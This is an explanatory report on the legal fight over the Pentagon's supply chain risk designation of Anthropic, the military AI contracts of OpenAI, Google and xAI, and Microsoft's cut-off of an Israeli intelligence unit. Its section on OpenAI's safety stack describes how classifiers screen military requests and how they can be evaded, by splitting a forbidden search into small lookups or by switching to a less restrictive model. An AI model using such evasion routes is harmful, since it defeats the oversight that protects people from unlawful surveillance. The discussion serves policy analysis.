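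The government argued that a dispute over contract terms involves no protected speech, and that the Pentagon would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term privately. Judge Lin rejected both points. Anthropic had been explaining its view of the proper limits on military AI, which is a matter of public concern even when it comes up in a negotiation. As for motive, the Pentagon had accepted the two prohibitions for two years, and no official mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement reached the press. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract. She took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have protected the company.

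Her second ground was due process under the Fifth Amendment. The designation damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its legal right to compete for government work. In her view, the two harms together entitled the company to notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the matter was truly urgent. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, in which the Pentagon had labelled the company Hesai a "Chinese military company".

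Earlier notice would have been useful because Michael's main concern in the memo was mistaken. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The company has no technical means of doing so, and by late March he had stopped making that claim. The government then argued that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. Lin answered that this concern was not urgent, because the Pentagon tests each new model before installing it and decides when to install it.

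Finally, she held that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic's conduct. The statute refers to an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system, which she read to mean covert acts, and Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped several required steps. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, and Hegseth did not discuss them in the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees, although the statute requires it. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael supplied it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

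Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Lin's ruling does not restore Anthropic's clause. She wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and the injunction does not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side in Washington, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a sound reason for the Pentagon to buy from another vendor, which Lin allowed, but a much weaker reason to tell the housing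 finance regulator to stop using Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in Washington, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They start from the 2018 Act's definition, under which a supply chain risk exists if anyone at all could manipulate a product and so keep the government from using it. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Katsas accepted that the company's intentions were noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes him.

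Anthropic answered that it had no remote "kill switch" for a deployed model. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using systems "trapped in amber". His argument is better than Michael's original one, because models improve within months and a military that never updated would soon fall behind. But every AI developer shapes its next model through training, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed in insisting on the two prohibitions, and the majority worried that a company so attached to its limits might train them into its models as well as write them into its contracts.

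On whether less intrusive measures were available, the majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer a clean break to a slow inquiry into every main contractor's use of Claude. The Pentagon did have a problem, since ending its own agreement with Anthropic would have left Claude inside Palantir's software, but it isn't clear that a designation was the only remedy. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that Justice Department lawyers told Lin's court that the Pentagon could tell its contractors not to use Claude even where the section 3252 designation did not apply.

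Hegseth had invoked urgency to skip the advance notice that the 2018 Act normally requires. The majority held that any mistake was harmless, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, the company responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. The judges reasoned that, having lost that challenge, Anthropic could not show that an earlier one would have helped. They rejected the constitutional claim for similar reasons, holding that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear the company after excluding it. The weakness of this reasoning is that the later hearing was before the same official who had already publicly announced a final decision.

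The First Amendment claim failed on causation. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon acted because of the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The judges had already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the determination in their April order, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

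### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had misread "manipulate". She argued that the words listed before it, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", limit it to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, the Act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated too.

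The text partly supports both sides. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and "extract data" need not involve malice, which favours Katsas. It also wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary". But if motive is irrelevant, a company that trains its model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons is manipulating the design so as to deny a use, and almost every commercial model would pose a supply chain risk. The majority's reading relies on the Act's other findings, on necessity and less intrusive measures, to limit the power, and the majority reviewed those findings deferentially.

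Kevin Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Lawfare, 2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind. Lin used legislative history this way to interpret section 3252, quoting a Senate report about counterfeit and malicious code.

Anthropic's experience gives some support to Henderson's warning about the next vendor. Before Lin's injunction, more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it. One partner had already switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company facing similar losses would probably give up its usage clause before the dispute reached a judge.

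### How far the two rulings conflict

The rulings are consistent as readings of the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. That definition requires an "adversary" who subverts a product, while the newer statute covers "any person" who manipulates one. So the government could lose under section 3252 and win under the newer statute on largely the same facts.

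The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. The two courts reviewed different acts, since Lin also considered the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, which went far beyond an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. But both had to decide why the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials wanted to punish the company for its public criticism, while the majority in Washington concluded that they were reacting to its refusal of a contract term.

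Some evidence supports each view. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened the designation and set one condition for avoiding it, that Anthropic accept the term. This fits the majority's account. The memo's complaints about the press and the attacks on the company's ideology fit Lin's account, as does the decision to announce the punishment on social media before anyone had written a risk assessment.

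Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing to let a customer use a product in a certain way is not itself speech, even if the company refuses on principle and explains why. If that is right, the First Amendment protects a vendor's public defense of its clause but not the clause itself. But the post adds that a language model is arguably made of expression, so an order to build a custom version might raise a compelled-speech claim.

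The due process disagreement is about urgency. The majority accepted that the Pentagon needed to act at once, yet Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep supplying it with Claude for up to six months. The government can reply that it was fighting a war with software it couldn't replace immediately, and that removing the software gradually is still a response to a danger. That explains the phase-out better than it explains the delay in giving Anthropic Michael's four pages, which it received sixteen days after the decision.

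### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company says the majority's rule grants "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and requires no evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress had ordered, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

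The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. The government had already appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco, which hears appeals from her court. Both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to wait until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

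The exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors' work on Pentagon systems. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's access to the rest of the government. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April despite the exclusion, which was already in effect.

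The two prohibitions no longer apply where the Pentagon has removed Claude. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic.

### Whose hearing it was

Lin thought Anthropic should have had a hearing before its exclusion, while Katsas thought a hearing afterwards was enough. Both were deciding when a company deserves to be heard before it loses government business. Neither case included the Americans whose records a model might search or the people abroad whom it might help to target. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but as amici curiae, outsiders who offer a court their views, they could not bring claims of their own.

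A complete victory for Anthropic would not have changed this. Suppose the Pentagon had taken Claude back with both prohibitions in place, and an analyst then used it to assemble files on thousands of Americans from purchased data. Those people would have no reason to suspect that the files existed. Anyone who did find out usually could not sue to enforce the prohibition, because it would be a term in a contract between other parties. Anthropic could complain of a breach if it learned of one, but it would have to weigh that against its relationship with a very large customer. After the Palantir episode, a vendor might hesitate even to ask about possible breaches.

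A statute with the same wording could give the people in those files a right to sue, or require the Pentagon to report such searches to Congress. Section 3252 already requires the Pentagon to report the exclusion of suppliers to Congress, which is why Hegseth wrote to the committees in March.

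## OpenAI's agreement and the contracts of the other AI companies

On 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks under the "all lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI said it had kept Anthropic's two limits and added a third. It could accept the standard and still claim these limits because they mostly refer to rules that already bind the Pentagon, whereas Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would apply even to uses the law allowed.

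### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI put an excerpt of the contract on its website the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines". The company's technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as those of a "social credit" system.

The contract language is more qualified. It allows use "for all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09, the main policy on the subject, requires only "appropriate" human judgment. If the Pentagon approves a weapon that picks its own targets, it could argue that no policy requires human control of that weapon and that the limit therefore does not apply. A model that ranks targets for an officer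 probably falls outside the limit anyway, because the officer makes the decision. Similarly, the ban on high-stakes decisions covers only decisions that existing rules already reserve for a human.

For intelligence work, the Pentagon must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, the National Security Act of 1947, its own directives and Executive Order 12333, which has governed the intelligence agencies since 1981. The contract also forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". On domestic law enforcement, it defers to the Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 law that generally keeps the Army out of civilian policing.

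Borrowing from existing law has the advantage that courts have interpreted the Fourth Amendment and FISA for decades. "Mass surveillance" has no settled legal definition, so a judge or arbitrator would have to supply one before enforcing a contract that simply banned it. According to Tillipman, the Pentagon had its own reason to accept this structure, which removed the risk of a vendor disabling a model during an operation.

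OpenAI also relies on safeguards outside the legal text. It deploys its models only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones, controls the safety stack, and sends cleared engineers to help the government. The company claims its deployment has more guardrails than any earlier classified deployment, including Anthropic's. Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagreed and called the contract "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an AI-first fighting force*.

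### The amendment of 2 March

The first version of OpenAI's agreement protected only "private information". That would have left location records, browsing histories and financial data from commercial brokers "up for grabs", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put it. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, and asked to rework the contract.

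On 2 March OpenAI published two new sentences. The first provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon records its understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The two sides had not formally signed the language when Axios saw it. They probably signed it later, since OpenAI, according to an Associated Press story in The Commercial Dispatch, confirmed in May that its deal was the one it had announced in early March.

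OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had affirmed that its own intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services. This promise does not appear in the two sentences. OpenAI said on its website that serving those agencies would take a new agreement, but Altman wrote on X that it would take "a follow-on modification". A modification is much easier, because the parties can make one as quietly as they like.

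A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording showed the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The official had a point, because within days the Pentagon had given OpenAI an explicit limit on the use of purchased data, one of the subjects Amodei had raised. But the Pentagon may have found the limit easy to accept because of how its lawyers and OpenAI's had worded it.

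The episode is also the best evidence for publishing these terms. Critics found the gap because OpenAI had posted the text, and the company went back to the Pentagon to change it within three days. But no regulator or court was involved, and the two parties could remove the added sentences just as quickly.

### What three phrases do

Tillipman points out that the amendment's opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", could limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, in which case it would add nothing to "all lawful purposes". They could also just reinforce a ban that stands on its own. She finds the first reading more likely because the agreement as a whole leaves interpretation to the Pentagon.

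The second sentence is some evidence to the contrary. The Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2021 that it needed no warrant to search purchased location data, so a ban that names purchased data would achieve very little if it covered only illegal searches. An arbitrator might well hold the Pentagon to the understanding it wrote down, but the published excerpt includes no procedure for disputes.

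The word "intentionally" matters more in daily use. Neither sentence defines domestic surveillance, and the second repeats the qualifier as "deliberate". Tillipman warns that compliance may depend on how officials describe a task rather than on what the model produces. For example, an analyst who compiles a detailed record of an American's movements while looking for a foreign agent did not set out to monitor an American.

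Some qualifier is hard to avoid because searches for foreign targets regularly turn up Americans, and a ban on every such result would make the tool useless for lawful intelligence work. Surveillance law also distinguishes the person an agency targets from people it picks up along the way. Tillipman suggests two ways to keep the exception from undermining the rule. The contract could define surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or it could require set procedures whenever such a result occurs. In a letter of 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

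OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so loosening those rules later would not loosen the contract. In the published text, only Directive 3000.09 has a date, 25 January 2023. That date could matter soon, because the president has ordered a new version of the directive and OpenAI could insist on the old one. The title of FISA, one of the surveillance laws, includes the year 1978, but Congress has amended the act many times since, and lawyers use the title for the current version. "Applicable" law usually means whatever law applies at the time. An unpublished clause may freeze the other rules, but as Tillipman notes, outsiders cannot check how the freeze works without the full agreement.

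Even a complete freeze would fix only the wording of the rules, not the Justice Department's reading of them.

### One search under three texts

Suppose an analyst on the staff of a regional military command has a file of phone locations that the Pentagon bought from a data broker. The file contains no names, but the place where a phone spends its nights usually gives away its owner. Some of the phones belong to Americans. The analyst asks a model for two things:

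1. List every phone that visited a certain foreign port last month, and show where each one went afterwards.
2. Follow forty phones that appeared at a protest in Ohio, and show where they have been over the past year.

Under Anthropic's ban, both answers depend on the word "mass". The first search could cover thousands of people, and if a few hundred of them are Americans, Anthropic could reasonably call it mass surveillance. The Pentagon could reply that its target was a foreign port. The second search targets Americans, but forty people may be too few to count as mass surveillance, so the ban might not cover it.

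OpenAI's amended term reverses these results. It does not contain the word "mass", so it seems to forbid the second search outright, because that search deliberately tracks Americans through commercial data. On this point OpenAI's wording is stricter than Anthropic's, unless the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" removes the protection. The first search is probably allowed, because any Americans in the results are there by accident. If the analyst works for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, the promise about intelligence agencies should rule out using the model for either search.

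If a contract allows "any lawful use" and adds no other limits, only the general law restricts the military. A military lawyer who follows the 2021 position on warrants would clear the first search. The second would need a proper intelligence purpose under the Pentagon's own rules, and a search that singled out protesters for their views would raise First Amendment problems. If the lawyer found a sufficient purpose, the contract would not block the search.

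| | Anthropic's ban | OpenAI's amended term | Bare "any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the search first | The analyst and military lawyers | The analyst and military lawyers | The analyst and military lawyers |
| Who outside the military could stop it in time | Nobody | OpenAI, if its safety stack catches it | Nobody, unless the vendor runs its own filters |
| What the vendor could argue later | That this was "mass" surveillance | That the tracking was "deliberate" | Only that the search was illegal |

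The first row is the same for all three contracts because the analyst running the search interprets the terms. The contracts differ in what a vendor could say afterwards, if it found out about the search. Before the search, the main difference comes from software.

### What the safety stack adds to the clause

When an officer sends a request to a model in the cloud, a classifier can score the request before the model answers. A classifier is usually a smaller model trained to recognise certain kinds of request. Another classifier can check the answer. Depending on the scores, the system can let the exchange through, refuse it or flag it for a person to review. OpenAI says it runs this system itself, can update the classifiers, and can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

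Unlike a contract clause, the stack acts before harm occurs, works even if the officer using the model has never heard of the contract, and can leave a record so that the vendor doesn't have to rely on rumours. Anthropic had no such control over the military version of Claude.

The stack has weaknesses too. A classifier has the text of a request but not its circumstances. It might catch the request about forty phones in Ohio, but a list of device numbers and coordinates does not show who owns the phones or why the analyst is interested. An analyst could also split a forbidden search into small lookups that each seem harmless. There is no public information on how much OpenAI's staff can see of prompts on a classified network.

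OpenAI also claims that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, since these would need a model on the device. That is true of a drone that has to work without a data link, but a weapon with a working link could take instructions from a distant server, and a model in the cloud could choose targets for many weapons at once. Cloud-only deployment makes some uses much harder, but it does not justify the company's statement that it is "confident that this cannot happen".

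*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that Palantir's Maven system had switched from Claude months earlier and that officers now use ChatGPT and Grok in it. OpenAI's published terms describe its direct agreement with the Pentagon and do not specify whether its classifiers work the same way when an officer reaches ChatGPT through the software of an integrator such as Palantir.

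Tillipman raises the problem of what happens if a classifier in the stack refuses a lawful request. The Pentagon could point out that it bought the model "for all lawful purposes", and OpenAI could point out that it kept "full discretion" over the stack. The contract language doesn't settle the dispute. Use must be consistent with "operational requirements", which helps the Pentagon, and also with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which OpenAI could say include its classifiers.

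The politics favour the Pentagon. Tillipman reads the January memo's demand for unconstrained models as covering technical filters as well as contract terms. OpenAI's control over its safety stack looks very much like the "capability to prevent use" that President Trump's June memorandum bars, and the built-in restrictions that the D.C. Circuit held against Anthropic in September. By the court's reasoning, a vendor with an effective safety stack is more exposed to a supply chain risk designation than one with an unenforced contract clause.

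Altman seems to understand how fragile the arrangement is. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told employees at a meeting Tillipman describes. He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably Elon Musk's xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

ChatGPT's competitor Grok is now available in the same software. Michael told reporters that Maven users had found Grok "way faster" than the alternatives, and that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. His reasoning is sound, since any vendor may fall behind or withdraw. But if ChatGPT declines an officer's request, the officer may be able to try Grok instead, and the refusal would then cause a delay of only a few seconds.

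The Pentagon also has a fair complaint about classifiers, because one that wrongly blocks a request during an operation could get people killed. OpenAI's remaining remedy is to end the contract if the government breaks it. That is cruder still, because it withdraws the model from everyone using it under the contract, and only after the violation. The government might also resist losing the model. The *Washington Post* reported that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had ordered the military to stop using it.

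### What the Freedom of Information Act produced

Almost everything above about OpenAI's terms comes from what the company chose to publish. The other way to learn them is through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency does not hand them over, but agencies may withhold classified material and companies' confidential business information.

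On 8 September 2026, the news site The Intercept published more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which it had obtained after suing with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. By then OpenAI's original award was almost fifteen months old, and the agreement for classified networks had been in force for more than six months. The release included a contract document for OpenAI's classified deployment, but *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reported that The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent records.

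The Intercept learned much more about the partnership than about forbidden uses. All four companies had agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and brief it on their models, and in return they could receive military datasets and briefings on operations and threats. They also promised "risk forecasting" exercises to predict the dangers their own products might pose. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they judge these risks, and wants independent assessors instead. Her objection applies equally to a vendor that verifies compliance with its own red lines.

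OpenAI's amendment of 27 February allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, where they help government staff set up and use the system. OpenAI had publicly presented its engineers as a safeguard. They may well be one, but their assigned job is to make the system useful to the command that hosts them.

The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. That section probably covers who monitors the model and what happens after a breach. None of the released Google or xAI documents has such a section, but those companies may still have oversight terms, because their agreements for classified networks had not yet been released. The government also blacked out the descriptions of new products that the Pentagon had added to the contracts, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

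Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the records cast doubt on the companies' red lines, since the companies had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" long before announcing those limits. The evidence for this is thin, because the phrase appears in a list of areas for refining the models, alongside intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, and an autonomous system is not necessarily a weapon.

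*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept, reported that one version of OpenAI's contract, P00003, sought a model with "minimal refusal rates", a disputed phrase. Another document, which both parties signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted this version that day, three weeks before the agreement for classified networks.

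OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document was an early Pentagon draft, that the company had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. This is plausible, because a draft and a final text can have the same number. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer at first confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

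Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the signed page. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon still sent out the wrong contract during a court case about that contract, and its lawyer could not tell the difference at first. The phrase would not necessarily contradict OpenAI's public promises, because a model that rarely refuses could still run behind OpenAI's classifiers.

Evans also told The Intercept that the signed agreement does not allow OpenAI's technology to be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract language that OpenAI published in February forbids this only when the technology would direct the weapons independently and a rule requires human control. Unless the unpublished parts go further, OpenAI has described a broader ban than its contract contains.

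The 27 February amendment appears to modify OpenAI's 2025 deal. HigherGov, a database of federal awards, lists that deal as an other transaction agreement that now runs to June 2027. That listing settles the contract type, which Tillipman had to leave open in March, when OpenAI had not disclosed it. Under this type of agreement, OpenAI has only the dispute procedure it negotiated, if there is one.

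Public databases add little to that. HigherGov lists the deal's potential value as $1,999,999 but also quotes the Pentagon's announcement of $200 million. The smaller figure is probably the money committed at the start.

The act is also limited to records that agencies hold, so it may not cover a private agreement between Palantir and a model developer.

### Google, xAI and the agreements of 1 May

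xAI had moved first among Anthropic's competitors. By 23 February it had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems and had accepted "all lawful use", according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). No one has reported any further limits in its contract.

Google followed on 27 April by amending its existing Pentagon contract (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026), while researchers at the company protested. Public knowledge of the terms comes from a single anonymous source. According to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

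In Google's contract, the parties agree that its system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". In contracts, "should not" is closer to advice than "shall not", which normally creates a duty. The oversight condition also seems to apply to both uses, so the sentence could be read as accepting mass surveillance of Americans under proper supervision. Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it expressly counts target selection as part of autonomous weapons.

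The larger difference is that Google agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI kept control of its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google replied that giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms is a responsible way to support national security. It also said it still opposes mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

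On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement allows "lawful operational use" and includes no contract terms.

Google's reported promise to adjust its filters suggests that not all of the other seven companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI, although The Decoder presumed they had. The Associated Press learned that one company, which it did not name, had secured language on human oversight of missions where AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. The same contract requires the Pentagon to use the tools consistently with constitutional rights and civil liberties. Nvidia and Reflection make open models, which a customer can run on its own machines.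 A vendor that supplies a model this way has no safety stack to rely on, so it has to put any limits it wants in the contract.

Warren's July letter asks for the full terms of all eight agreements, including changes that either side proposed during negotiations, and an explanation of any differences between them. She also asks whether OpenAI's terms changed between February and May, and whether the Pentagon offered other companies narrower language than it offered Anthropic. According to Warren, the Pentagon had given Congress no details beyond the standard of lawful use, although she had already written in March. She sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, but her footnoted sources for the contracts' contents are the Pentagon's press release, OpenAI's website and newspaper reports.

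## Microsoft and Google in Israel: one vendor enforces its terms, another contract forbids it

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud and AI services it sold to Israel's Ministry of Defense, after finding evidence that supported press reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians. No AI company has publicly cut off the Pentagon for breaking a usage clause. Google and Amazon sell similar cloud and AI services to the Israeli government under a 2021 contract called Project Nimbus, which, according to leaked documents, forbids them to disable services as Microsoft did.

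### How the breach came to light

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance. After employees raised concerns, Microsoft ran a first internal review and hired an outside firm that it did not name, according to Fortune. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On 15 May Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms.

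On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published a much more specific account, about Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, which is roughly equivalent to the American National Security Agency. +972's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents. In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a segregated area inside Azure. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but with Azure it began to keep the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank.

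By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said it had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

Microsoft replied that it had never known of any such surveillance and that its work with the unit was on cybersecurity. Nine days later it announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. It acknowledged that the new allegations were more precise than the earlier ones.

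### What Microsoft could and could not see

Covington did not examine the recordings. Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. The lawyers worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

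That explanation is only partly satisfying. Microsoft could not have listened to the calls, but Covington relied on the company's own records, many of which must have existed during the first review. The journalists may have helped mainly by telling Microsoft which unit, country and kind of file to look for.

Some employees may have known already. An intelligence source told +972 that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the unit was running out of server space for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft's later reforms include a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances outside the United States. The company has not explained how the review relates to this case, but local employees with clearances may be the best placed to notice a breach in a military project and yet be legally barred from telling head office.

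The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticises the inquiry for never examining the data itself. But if cloud companies could open classified files whenever they suspected a breach, few armies would store anything with them. Microsoft accepted weaker proof to keep its promise not to open customers' files. The Israeli army said after the August article that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with the storage records.

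This kind of inquiry cannot cover every use. Microsoft said in May that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does in government clouds run by other providers.

### The term, and what Microsoft switched off

Microsoft describes its relationship with the ministry as a standard commercial one, so the ministry had accepted the same acceptable use policy and AI code of conduct as any other customer. The ministry had no special military contract that set out forbidden uses. In May, Microsoft said its standard terms require human oversight and access controls, and forbid uses that inflict harm or affect people in ways the law prohibits. From August it relied more narrowly on the terms' ban on mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft has not quoted that clause in any of its statements on the case.

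The word "mass" could cause argument over a search of a few hundred Americans' phones, but it was not much of a problem for an archive covering millions of people. Microsoft still interpreted its own term, gathered the evidence and chose the penalty. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final report on the case, adds that the ministry had an opportunity to show that its use complied with the terms, but doesn't make clear whether this came before or after Microsoft turned off the services. The Palestinians on the recordings had no part in the process.

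Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions, including some storage and AI services. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reported that Unit 8200 lost large-scale data processing and AI analysis tools, while Microsoft remained a key supplier to the army. The company still provides Israel's defense ministry with software, Azure and translation, and helps protect the country against cyberattacks. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the army had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and that Microsoft would not say how it would stop the unit from moving its work to one of them. Amnesty International welcomed the decision but wanted a review of all Microsoft's contracts with Israel.

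### Where the data went

Unit 8200 had already moved its archive by the time Microsoft acted. According to the Guardian's reporting, cited in JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*, the unit took the data out of the Netherlands soon after the August article, reportedly to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the army responded to requests for comment. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* reports that the Dutch data centre held up to 8,000 terabytes of the data.

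According to Lawfare, unnamed Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data, and that no damage resulted. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the loss. Israel Hayom reported that moving to another provider would take time, which suggests at least some disruption.

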